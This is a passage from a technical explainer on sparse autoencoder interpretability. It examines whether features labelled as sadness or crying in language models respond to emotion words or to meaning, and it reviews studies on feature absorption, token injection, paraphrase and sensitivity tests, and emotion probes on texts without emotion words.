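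Here 𝔼 is the average over the random variation, and *u* is the cutoff λ/2 divided by the typical size of one number. With λ/*b* = 0.2 and 400 directions, *u* is 0.2 × 20 / 2 = 2. The bound is then 0.798 × 0.135 / 2 = 0.054, so at most about 5.4 percent of the energy survives. The table also gives the exact average, calculated from the expression that Ma and colleagues bound in their proof.

| Directions (*k* − 1) | Typical size of one number | *u* | Upper bound on surviving energy | Exact average |
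|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20*b* | 0.5 | above 100% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.10*b* | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 0.05*b* | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 0.03*b* | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue with the same energy as the whole spread-out part (*a* = *b*) keeps 0.9² = 81 percent of that energy in every row. With only 25 directions, the bound is useless and much of the variation remains.

Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the *K* largest activations. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for this rule. The surviving share of the spread-out energy is at most

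$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\big(2\ln(2(k-1))+2\big)$$

With *K* = 10 and 900 directions, that is about 19 percent. The cue keeps its full strength if it is among the ten largest.

For grief, the cue could be the word "tears". The variation is everything else that differs between grieving characters, such as a wardrobe nobody opens, a voicemail played repeatedly, or a man who stops cooking. The sparse code keeps "tears" and discards most of the rest. A search that compares sad texts with neutral ones would then find the "tears" feature, which would separate the two groups well as long as the sad texts mention tears.

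The theorem simplifies how real SAEs work. It assumes that the SAE already has the right directions and leaves out the training needed to find them. It assumes an exact solution to the minimization, whereas a real SAE approximates one with a single pass through its encoder. It also allows negative codes, which ReLU rules out.

Two of the theorem's assumptions about the behavior itself probably matter more. One is that each text spreads over all the directions at once. But a story about a widower may lie mostly along a few, such as widowhood and meals, and an SAE could keep those as separate features. The SAE would still have no single feature for sadness, but it would not lose the variation.

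The theorem also assumes that the variation averages out to zero, so the cue is the only thing the texts have in common. If all sad texts share a direction for sadness, that direction is as stable as a word, and the theorem applies to it in the same way. The theorem therefore shows that sparse codes favor whatever is stable and concentrated in one direction. Whether this puts sadness at a disadvantage depends on how strong its shared direction is. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, in which inserting a few tokens activated many supposed reasoning features.

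### Feature absorption

The sparsity penalty also encourages absorption, in which a narrow feature such as grief activates in place of a general one for sadness.

Let **s** be the direction for sadness and **r** the direction for whatever grief adds to it, both of length 1 and perpendicular. An ordinary sad text has activity **s**, and a grieving one has **s** + **r**. The SAE can encode the grieving text in two ways:

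| | Active features | Reconstruction | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | sadness at 1, grief at 1 | **s** + **r** | 2λ |
| Absorption | grief alone at √2, along (**s** + **r**)/√2 | **s** + **r** | 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the sparsity penalty is about 30 percent lower with absorption. This requires the sadness feature to be inactive on the grieving text. Its encoder can achieve this with the direction **s** − **r**, which gives 1 on the ordinary sad text and 1 − 1 = 0 on the grieving one. The code still contains the information about sadness, but the grief feature now encodes it.

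The saving depends on grief nearly always occurring with sadness. Ma and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "short" that displaces a broader feature for words starting with "s", which always applies to "short". They distinguish absorption from their own result, which doesn't require features to overlap. In the example above, sadness has a strong direction of its own but is still displaced.

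Absorption can make a meaning feature look like a word feature. For example, a feature for widows may take over from a sadness feature on sentences about widows. If most of a test's sad sentences without the word "sad" are about widows, the sadness feature will be inactive on them, just as a detector for "sad" would be. Adding the word helps to tell the two apart, because a word detector should activate on "the widow was sad", while the sadness feature may well stay inactive. Unlike the word detector, the sadness feature should activate on text about a child whose best friend has moved away, even if the text contains no emotion word.

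### Common words and unstable features

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 Small, which are the source of the GPT-2 sadness features on Neuronpedia. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common token pairs.

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this to the training data. An SAE learns from one token position at a time, and some short sequences occur millions of times more often in web text than an arbitrary one, so reconstructing a common sequence better reduces the loss each time it occurs. A feature for the word "sad" is therefore useful far more often than one for quiet bereavement, which helps with only a small and varied set of passages. Short sequences also largely determine the model's activations. When Dooms and Wilhelm gave GPT-2 Small only the last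 three tokens of a text, the activations were generally close to those on the full text, even in later layers.

A feature that activates on "mourning" by itself could also activate on a funeral scene that never uses the word, so these percentages don't measure how many features ignore meaning. In layer 8, 24 percent of the features did not respond to any single token. Some of these also did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm inspected them and found them more semantic. They would be a sensible place to look for sadness features, though the search would miss any feature that responds to both a sad situation and a word for it.

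A larger SAE is not an obvious remedy, because Dooms and Wilhelm found that each feature responds to fewer different tokens as the number of features grows. They instead give the SAE a lookup table with one learned list of numbers per token. In the notation used for the decoder earlier, the reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{L}(t) + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F$$

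where **L**(*t*) is the table's entry for the current token *t*. The entry starts out as the model's activity on that token without any context. Since the table already supplies what "sad" contributes on its own, the SAE has less reason to spend a feature on the word.

The new SAEs matched the old reconstruction quality with about 25 percent fewer active features, and fewer than 5 percent of their features activated on any single token. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated features blind on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for SAEs that keep the *K* largest activations. But they rated only 20 features per SAE and call the result preliminary. The table works on single tokens, so a fixed phrase such as "in tears" could still get its own feature.

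Features tied to spelling are also less likely to reappear when researchers train the SAE again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if the decoder directions of that feature and one in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52 percent of the features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other runs (stable), and about 10 percent recurred in at most 5 percent (unstable).

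A language model described the features. Among descriptions that predicted a feature's activity reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of those for unstable features and 11.3 percent of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent for unstable features and 32.0 percent for stable ones. So a sadness feature that appears in only one run may track specific wording rather than the concept.

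A feature's recurrence in every run is much weaker evidence that it tracks meaning. The stable features include one for the word "firm" and one for words related to peace and calmness, such as "peaceable". A feature for mourning words would probably be just as stable. The test would also eliminate very few features from SAEs trained with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, as Bloom's were, because fewer than 1 percent of the features in such SAEs were unstable.

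Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together cover much the same region of activity in every run, but that each run divides it differently. If sadness occupies several directions instead of one, two SAEs could both capture it without sharing a sadness feature.

### Features shared by a word and its meaning

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) gives a reason to expect concepts to have stable directions. Parts of a transformer, including the step that produces the next-token scores, read the residual stream through fixed linear maps. For such a map to read "sad" from many different texts, the texts must have matching components along the direction the map reads. Sadness would then have a shared direction, and the sparsity theorem would apply to it as it does to a cue. But the argument doesn't determine the size of that component, and the penalty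 still removes it if it is smaller than λ/2.

To test the idea, Saurez and colleagues trained SAEs on texts that imply an animal class without naming it. These SAEs took the outputs of single attention heads as input, not the residual stream. For each class, the researchers compared the 32 features most active on the class word with the 32 most often active on its members. The two sets shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles, even though the class words never appeared in the training texts.

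A feature for one particular string could not produce this overlap. But the animal texts are species names, so the overlap is only between related words, much like what a feature for a family of synonyms would produce. It doesn't show that describing a situation activates the same features as the word for it. Some of the shared features may also be active for every kind of animal.

The emotion results are closer to the question, and much weaker. Saurez and colleagues assigned each sentence to one of six emotions by comparing its features with those of the emotion words. They did the same with the heads' raw outputs, and they also had the model choose a class through its own next-token probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, the accuracies were:

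| Method | Animals | Emotions |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 92.1% | 38.3% |
| Raw outputs, without an SAE | 84.2% | 52.4% |
| The model's own next-token probabilities | 99.7% | 68.4% |

Guessing would get about 17 percent of the six-way choices right. The SAE improved accuracy for animals but reduced it by 14 points for emotions. This would be expected if an emotion is spread over more directions than a class of animals is. However, Saurez and colleagues used only a few hundred emotion sentences, which may be too few to train a good SAE. The top two rows also show only the best attention head for each method, which makes both methods look better than they are.

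In GPT-2 Small, classifying emotions from the SAE features was 17.7 percent accurate, about the same as guessing. Using the raw head outputs was no better, at 17.4 percent, so the SAE didn't cause this failure. The model's own probabilities were 49.8 percent accurate, so GPT-2 Small has usable information about emotions that this method didn't find in any single head's output.

### Training on longer stretches of text

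A word occupies one or two tokens, while a mood usually lasts for sentences. Some newer SAEs make use of this difference.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20 percent of the features as "high-level" and train them to stay similar from one token to the next. The high-level features have to reconstruct the activity as well as they can by themselves, and the remaining features help with what is left. An extra loss term compares neighboring tokens:

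$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t,\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_{t-1})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t,\mathbf{z}^{(j)}_{t-1})\big)}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{(i)}_t$ is the list of high-level activations at token *t* of the *i*-th of *N* samples, and sim is cosine similarity. The term is small when a token's high-level activations are more similar to those of the previous token than to those of tokens in other samples. A second term makes the same comparison in the other direction. Comparing across samples prevents the easy solution of giving the high-level activations the same values everywhere.

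Bhalla and colleagues tested the contrastive term by replacing it with a plain penalty on differences between neighbors. They used exam questions as texts and the small model Pythia-160M, and trained probes on five features at a time. Without the contrastive term, the probes' accuracy fell by 7 points at identifying a question's subject and by 10 points at identifying which question a token came from. The full method was almost as good at reconstruction as two standard SAEs, explaining 94 percent of the variance compared with 95 percent for each SAE.

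Subject matter is a limited proxy for emotion, because a feature for funerals would meet the same training goal as one for sadness. A feature that activates at "sad" and stays active for the rest of the paragraph would also meet that goal.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and trains SAEs on activity averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Averaging weakens anything that appears only briefly. Suppose "sad" adds 5.5 along one direction at a single token, while a sad situation adds 2.0 along another direction at 20 tokens of a 32-token chunk. After averaging, the word contributes 5.5/32 ≈ 0.17 and the situation contributes (20 × 2.0)/32 = 1.25. The word's peak was almost three times as strong as the situation's, but its average is about one-seventh as strong.

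The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation over a chunk of text. The Cross-Chunk SAE instead predicts the average for a neighboring chunk from the same document. Wording found only in one chunk helps little with that prediction, so training favors what the two chunks share.

Wang and colleagues compared these SAEs with two that work on single tokens, a standard one and a temporal one, all on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. A language model classified 1,000 random features from each SAE, rating 34.8 percent of the Mean-Chunk features as high-level, compared with 17.2 percent for the standard SAE and 16.8 percent for the temporal one. However, the classifier received only passages that strongly activate a feature, and these often contain both the concept and its usual words.

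They examined this problem using backtracking, in which a text revises an earlier plan. They selected one backtracking feature from each SAE and tested it on passages rewritten without the usual cue words. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66 percent of these passages, while the feature from each of the two token-level SAEs detected under 5 percent.

The gap is this large partly because the rewriting specifically removed words that activated the token-level features, but did not do the same for the Mean-Chunk feature. Wang and colleagues' scoring method may also explain some of the difference. When they averaged the standard SAE's features over 128-token chunks before scoring, its backtracking feature became 24 points better at rejecting passages that contained the cue words without backtracking, but 31 points worse at detecting the original passages.

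Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. It ranked the right passage among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0 percent of the time, compared with 64.1 percent for the temporal SAE. This is good evidence that Cross-Chunk's features respond to more than exact wording, but the matches may reflect topic rather than mood, since two passages from one document usually share both.

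None of these comparisons tested sadness. A chunk-level feature should work well for a passage that is mournful throughout, but it has only one value for each chunk of at least 32 tokens, so if Ana is crying and Ben is whistling in the same chunk, it cannot show which of them is sad.

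## Tests that plant trigger words or rewrite the sentence

A researcher who suspects that a feature responds only to certain words can plant those words in text about something else and see whether the feature activates. The opposite test is to reword a text while keeping its meaning, in which case a feature that tracks the meaning should stay active. Ma and colleagues ran both tests on a large scale, using candidate features for reasoning. The same tests can be used on features for sadness, but the percentages from the reasoning study can't be applied to them.

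### Token injection

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts, each 64 tokens long, and selected the 100 features that best separated the two groups. To find each feature's likely triggers, they ranked tokens by the feature's average activity over all occurrences of each token in the reasoning texts. They ranked pairs and triples of adjacent tokens the same way.

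They then compared 500 ordinary texts with 500 containing planted triggers. They planted them in eight ways, including putting three top tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, replacing random words with them, and inserting a pair or triple together. For a hypothetical crying feature, the top tokens might be "tears", "sobbing" and "wept", and a modified text might begin "tears sobbing wept The council approved the new car park."

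Cohen's *d* measures the shift:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{planted}}-\bar{a}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{planted}}^2+s_{\text{ordinary}}^2\right)}$$

Each $\bar{a}$ is the feature's average activity in one group, and each *s* is that group's standard deviation. The simple form of $s_{\text{pooled}}$ holds because the groups are the same size. Suppose the crying feature averages 0.2 on the ordinary texts, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and 1.4 on the modified ones, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The pooled standard deviation is √((0.36 + 3.24)/2) = 1.34, so *d* is 1.2/1.34, or about 0.89.

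Ma and colleagues classify a feature by whichever method of planting trigger words gives the largest shift. The table shows their thresholds and results for the 14 main configurations, which combine seven model layers with two reasoning datasets. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and a small reasoning model from DeepSeek.

| Category | Shift | Lowest to highest share of candidates | Average share |
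|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* ≥ 0.8 | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ *d* < 0.8 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ *d* < 0.5 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | *d* < 0.2 | 10–55% | 26% |

The shift also has to be statistically significant, but with 500 texts per group, any *d* of 0.2 or more easily meets that requirement. Choosing the best of eight attempts adds few false positives, because if planting had no effect, chance would produce a *d* of 0.2 in at least one attempt for fewer than 1 percent of features.

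The planted tokens therefore activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidates, if small effects count. With a small effect (*d* = 0.2), a random modified text would produce more activity than a random ordinary one only 56 percent of the time, assuming activity is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups. With a *d* of 0.8, it would do so 71 percent of the time.

Ma and colleagues ran 22 configurations in all. The other eight added three models and two alternative ways of ranking the candidates, widening the range to 43–96 percent. They also show that the result varies greatly by model. In Gemma-2-2B, only 1 or 2 percent of the candidates showed a large effect, depending on the dataset.

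### Why injection alone cannot convict a sadness feature

Injecting trigger words is a better test for reasoning features than for sadness features. A text can contain "therefore" without any reasoning, so a reasoning feature shouldn't respond much to the word alone. But if "sobbing" appears in a report about a car park, someone in the text is probably crying, and a good detector of crying should respond. We would expect the imagined feature's *d* of 0.89 from either a word detector or a true detector of crying.

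Planting the trigger words at the start makes this problem worse, because the model then reads them with almost no context to suggest another meaning. In the one configuration for which Ma and colleagues compared the methods, planting words at the start gave the largest shift for about 70 percent of the features. A fairer test of a crying feature would plant the words after a context that rules out crying, as in "The words on Friday's spelling test were 'tears', 'sobbing' and 'wept'."

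Planted words can provide strong evidence against a feature tracking a concept when they resemble words for that concept only in spelling. Feature 200 in layer 5 of GPT-2, which has descriptions about crying, also promotes the endings that turn "cry" into "crystal". If "crystal" in a text about glassware activated it strongly, that would be good evidence that it tracks a string of letters.

Cohen's *d* also doesn't measure how strongly the feature responds to text that actually expresses the concept. Many SAE features are exactly zero on ordinary text, so even a tiny response to the modified text can give a large *d*. Suppose a feature is zero on every ordinary text and averages 0.1 on the modified ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pooled standard deviation is 0.071, so *d* is 0.1/0.071 = 1.4, and the feature is classified as token-driven even if it reaches 30 when a character actually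 cries.

Ma and colleagues do compare the sizes for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. The figures below are activity levels across its 100 candidates:

| | Ordinary text | With planted tokens | Reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 416.5 | 549.8 | 558.3 |
| Median | 26.2 | 68.5 | 144.2 |

They point out that planting the tokens raises mean activation almost to its level on reasoning text, and it does close 94 percent of the gap. But a few very active features dominate the mean. By the median, planting closes only 36 percent of the gap, so the tokens probably account for less than half of the response in many features. This configuration also had the highest share of context-dependent features among the 14 main ones, at 55 percent, so planting may well close more of the gap in the others.

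A feature can pass the injection test and still respond to wording rather than meaning. Its trigger could be a phrase longer than three tokens, such as "cried herself to sleep", or a style of writing that a few tokens can't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore put the context-dependent features through a harder test.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

For this test, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and phrases, along with some reasoning texts that activate it strongly and its activity at each token. The model proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects. It then wrote texts of two kinds:

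- **False positives** fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning. One counts if the feature's highest activity on it exceeds half the maximum over the original reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** paraphrase the feature's strongest reasoning texts, keeping the content and changing the vocabulary, syntax or style. One counts if the feature stays below a tenth of that threshold, or 5 percent of the maximum.

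Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three valid ones of each. It then gave a final verdict on the feature.

Suppose the crying feature reaches 40 on its strongest text. A text that isn't about crying would have to score above 20 to count as a false positive. A plausible candidate is "Artificial tears relieve dry eyes, and tears also protect the cornea." For a false negative, the tester needs a text about crying that scores below 2. Gemini might rewrite "She sobbed at the airport" as "At the airport she pressed a sleeve to her eyes, and her shoulders shook." If that paraphrase scored 3, it would not count as a false negative, even though 3 is over 90 percent below the feature's maximum.

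After the trigger-word injection tests, 364 features in the 14 main configurations were classed as context-dependent. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration, 248 in total. Gemini judged that none was a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. Another 126 tests in the other eight configurations also found none.

Feature 14872 in Gemma-3-4B, one of the published cases, shows both how convincing this evidence can be and where it is weak. The feature activates on a passage that works out how to share four bananas between two friends, with phrasing such as "I should divide the total number of bananas". It barely activates on a paraphrase that does the same division without "I should", which is a good counterexample because the reasoning is plainly still there. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects "I" or "me" combined with words such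 as "need" and "should".

The false positives for the same feature are less persuasive. In one, someone assembling a bookshelf writes "I first need to determine which board is the bottom piece" and decides to look for the pre-drilled holes. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning. But their definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning, and the bookshelf text looks like a modest example of that.

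Conversely, some paraphrases may remove the concept being tested. Feature 491 is active on text in which a writer explains how they will approach a question about multilingual software. The paraphrase states that translation alone is not enough and that the software's architecture has to change. It keeps the conclusion but drops the thinking aloud, which may be what the feature was supposed to track. Ma and colleagues describe no human check of whether the paraphrases preserve the meaning. In a test of sadness, shaking shoulders can also mean laughter, so a crying feature might respond weakly to the airport paraphrase even if it tracks the concept of crying.

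Finding failures also doesn't establish how often they occur. Gemini can write 50 paraphrases over ten rounds and needs only three that don't activate the feature, so a feature that stayed active on 94 percent of them could still fail. Most features did much worse. Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds for 153 features, and 115 of them needed at most two, which means that at least three of at most ten attempts of each kind succeeded. But Gemini had seen the trigger words and wrote its texts to separate them from the reasoning, so ordinary rewording might cause far fewer failures.

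Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how ordinary rewording affects features, using SAEs from the same Gemma Scope 2 collection that Ma and colleagues used for Gemma 3. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased 300 English sentences from news, children's and travel writing without seeing any features. Native speakers accepted 96 percent of the paraphrases unchanged and corrected the rest. In Gemma-3-27B, features whose descriptions were about content were inactive on the English paraphrase 14.8 percent of the time at layer 16 and 7.3 percent at layer 53.

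These features were already likely to stay active on paraphrases, because Karne selected only those that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. A feature for an English word would rarely pass that test. Features that are active on a large share of all text would pass easily and would also rarely miss a paraphrase. So the low miss rates don't contradict Ma and colleagues' result. They do show that SAE features can stay active when a sentence is reworded, and that a sadness feature that missed most faithful paraphrases would be doing poorly compared with the features Karne selected.

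### The sensitivity test

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs no hypothesis about what a feature detects. For each feature, they collected the ten snippets that activate it most strongly and five more chosen at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. Each snippet contains the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new texts with the traits the snippets share. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of ten such texts that activate it.

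They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features whose descriptions predicted their activity well (an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9), 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2 percent) with 0.2 or less.

Ten texts give only a rough estimate for one feature. A feature that truly activates on 70 percent of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15 percent of the time. But chance can't explain all the low scores. If all 1,347 features had a true rate of 90 percent, only about two would score 0.5 or less.

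The generated texts could also have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had human judges compare new texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where the new texts came from. The judges rated 79 percent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 percent of 24 real texts. They rated all 16 texts written for a different feature as unrelated or only weakly related. The low scores therefore mostly reflect the features rather than the quality of the generated texts. For three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero, however, Tian and colleagues suspect that the generated texts put the key words right at the start, leaving the feature too little context.

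Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. For the Gemma-2-2B layer, it was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven types showed the same trend. A narrow "widow" feature from a large SAE may have a tidier description than a broad feature but miss more of the text that fits its description.

These averages exclude many features, which limits what they show about sadness. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens. GPT-2's feature 15771, which is active on 0.004 percent of tokens, would have about 80 examples and should pass. They also required a feature to remain active on at least 90 percent of its shortened snippets, because otherwise a failure might only reflect the shortening. Together, the two filters removed 51 percent of the features from the narrowest of the large SAEs and 79 percent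 from the widest. The second filter should keep a feature that responds to the word "tears", which needs little context, but would probably remove one that responds to a widower clearing out a wardrobe, which may need several sentences.

### Why high sensitivity cannot acquit a feature

In a test of the crying feature, GPT-4.1-mini would receive 15 snippets in which "tears" or "sobbing" is marked as the activating token, with instructions to preserve whatever the examples have in common. It would very likely write ten new sentences containing "tears" or "sobbing", and a feature that detects only those words would then score 10 out of 10.

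Tian and colleagues' published examples show this. For a feature active on "watermelon", the new texts are about subjects such as a sorbet, a pregnancy craving and a birthday party, and each contains the word "watermelon". Tian and colleagues want to know whether a feature covers everything that resembles its examples. Any word the examples share is part of that resemblance, so repeating it is not a flaw for their purpose.

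They checked for copying and found that a generated text shares a run of five or more tokens with a real example slightly less often than two real examples do. But a word detector could activate on a single shared token, so this check can't rule one out. The human check can't either, because the judges saw only generated texts that failed to activate the feature, and testing a crying feature requires explaining why the other texts activated it.

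The test would be more useful if the generated texts could not include the feature's top 20 or 30 tokens or their other forms. A crying feature that scored 0.9 with the original instructions and 0.1 with the ban would almost certainly depend on those words. If it still scored 0.8 with the ban, those words could not explain the score, though other vocabulary might.

### Why a feature can drop out of a good paraphrase

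A low score doesn't prove that a feature tracks wording. A narrower feature may have absorbed the case. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another cause in SAEs that keep only the *K* highest-scoring features. A feature can drop out because another feature now scores higher, even though its own score has hardly changed. In one case, a feature ranked last of the 128 that the SAE kept, 0.022 above the cutoff. On a paraphrase, it fell to 155th and was dropped.

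Huang and colleagues defined sensitivity as the chance that a feature active on a text is also active on its paraphrase. In SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, active features closest to the cutoff went inactive on the paraphrase 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest from it. Less common features were the most likely to go inactive. Raising *K* from 32 to 128 lowered their average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while the number of features in the SAE made almost no difference.

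This is hard to reconcile with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider and rises when more features are active at once. The difference may be partly because their large SAEs give each feature its own fixed threshold, so other features cannot turn it off. The two studies also measured different things. Huang and colleagues used true paraphrases, averaged the model's activity over each text, and saw the decline mainly in the less common features. Neither study shows which effect would matter more for a sadness feature.

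When testing such a feature, it helps to check its score before the cutoff is applied. Suppose the cutoff is 2.0, and a crying feature scores 2.1 on "She sobbed at the airport" and 1.9 on the paraphrase. It would look like a word detector if one recorded only whether it was active, even though its response barely changed. A drop from 30 to zero would be stronger evidence that the feature depends on the wording. Features in the GPT-2 SAEs on Neuronpedia don't compete in this way, but one near its own threshold can also become inactive after a small change in score.

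### Which results would decide

Planted words and paraphrases fill the two informative cells of the four-cell design, so their results need to be interpreted together. For the crying feature, the planted words should appear in contexts where nobody cries, and the paraphrases should describe crying without using any trigger words.

| Trigger words, nobody crying | Crying, no trigger words | Most likely reading |
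|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | The feature tracks the words |
| Inactive | Active | The feature tracks the event |
| Active | Active | It responds to both, or to something broader, such as distress |
| Inactive | Inactive | It needs both at once, or the test texts are poor |

Wang and colleagues used this pairing for reasoning. They averaged the share of passages without cue words that a feature detected and the share of passages with only the cue words on which it was correctly inactive. Reporting the two numbers separately is better, because a feature that is never active scores 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, a feature that is always active scores the reverse, and both average 50 percent.

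The result in the second row would also need controls for related emotions. Lamsiyah and colleagues require a semantic description to distinguish a feature from its neighbors, which for crying means testing texts about anger, fear and silent grief. The researcher should also write all the paraphrases before looking at the feature's activity on any of them, have people confirm that the character is still crying in each, and report the proportion that activate the feature. Three results picked from 50 attempts would not be enough to accept or reject the description.

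Nobody appears to have published this combination of tests for a feature for sadness, grief or crying. Researchers have mostly chosen emotion features by the kind of contrast that Ma and colleagues found unreliable for choosing reasoning features. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* used such a contrast and reports that a grief passage activates features including those for absence, loneliness and physical heaviness, but these features could still be responding only to specific words.

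*Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* has stronger evidence because it also selected features by how much they affect the emotion the model names. A feature for the word "tears" could still pass that test, because the word is a good reason to answer "sadness". The same study found that fear depends on a few features with strong effects, while sadness is spread over more features. If so, each sadness feature may cover only some sad situations and score poorly on paraphrases by itself, so it would make sense to test the whole group as well.

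Some of the material for such a test already exists. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) is a set of short clinical scenes that convey eight emotions, including sadness, without naming them, each paired with neutral text. Someone testing a crying feature would have to select or write scenes in which a character cries, and add passages that use words like "tears" or "cry" without sadness, such as passages about onions, eye drops and spelling tests.

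## What happens when the emotion words are removed

Michael Keeman, the clinical psychologist who wrote the scenes in *AIPsy-Affect*, first used such texts in *Whether, Not Which*, a study from March 2026. One describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched, the coffee cold, and a man's photo and a small urn across from the woman's seat. Most readers would recognize grief at once, though no word in the text names it. The only word that matches Keeman's lists of emotion words and of positive and negative terms is "cold", which describes the coffee.

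### Two sets of texts and six models

Keeman wrote 96 of these vignettes, twelve for each of eight emotions: grief, rage, terror, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. The rules banned emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states. Each emotion has four vignettes on each of three topics. For grief, the topics are a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without emotional content.

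The comparison set has 80 texts with emotion words, ten per emotion. They come from crowd-enVENT, a collection of events that crowdworkers described and labelled with the emotion they had felt. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) lists the 13 labels the crowdworkers could choose from, and none is close to vigilance. Keeman doesn't explain where the ten vigilance texts came from.

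Keeman tested Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. He put each text into a prompt that gives two worked examples and then asks for the emotion, and recorded the residual stream at the colon after "Answer". He then trained logistic regression probes either to separate emotional from neutral texts or to sort the emotional ones into eight classes.

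The readings therefore come from a model that is about to name an emotion, and they may differ from readings taken when it reads a story without a question. The worked examples made little difference. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, leaving them out changed the eight-way AUROC from 0.934 to 0.938.

### Near-perfect detection, slightly weaker sorting

The table gives the AUROC at each model's best layer. The last two columns are for eight-way probes that Keeman trained on one set of texts and tested on the other.

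| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Eight emotions, with emotion words | Eight emotions, no emotion words | Trained with words, tested without | Trained without words, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 |
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 |
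| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 |

The probes still separated emotional from neutral texts almost perfectly when the texts contained no emotion words, and they reached that level within the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. Eight-way AUROC was 1.1 to 6.6 points lower than on texts with emotion words. The drop was largest in the 1B models and at most 1.9 points in the others.

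Keeman concludes that the models have two mechanisms. One detects that a text is emotional and doesn't need emotion words, while the other identifies the emotion and partly depends on them. But identifying the emotion is also a harder task. Telling amazement from admiration takes finer information than telling either from a routine scene, so a single mechanism could score 1.000 on detection and 0.95 on identification. The near-perfect eight-way scores on the comparison set don't rule out a single mechanism, because words such as "furious" make the emotion easy to identify.

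The drop may also have causes other than the missing words, because the two sets contain different texts. The vignettes are third-person narratives of about 116 words by one psychologist, while the comparison texts are crowdworkers' reports of their own experiences. A cleaner comparison would use each vignette twice, once unchanged and once with a sentence such as "She was grieving" added. This would compare the sad-only and word-and-sad cells of the four-cell design while keeping the rest of the text the same.

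The small samples also make the exact size of the drop uncertain. Keeman's 95 percent interval for base Llama-3-8B runs from 0.972 to 1.003, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1.

### The vivid neutral texts

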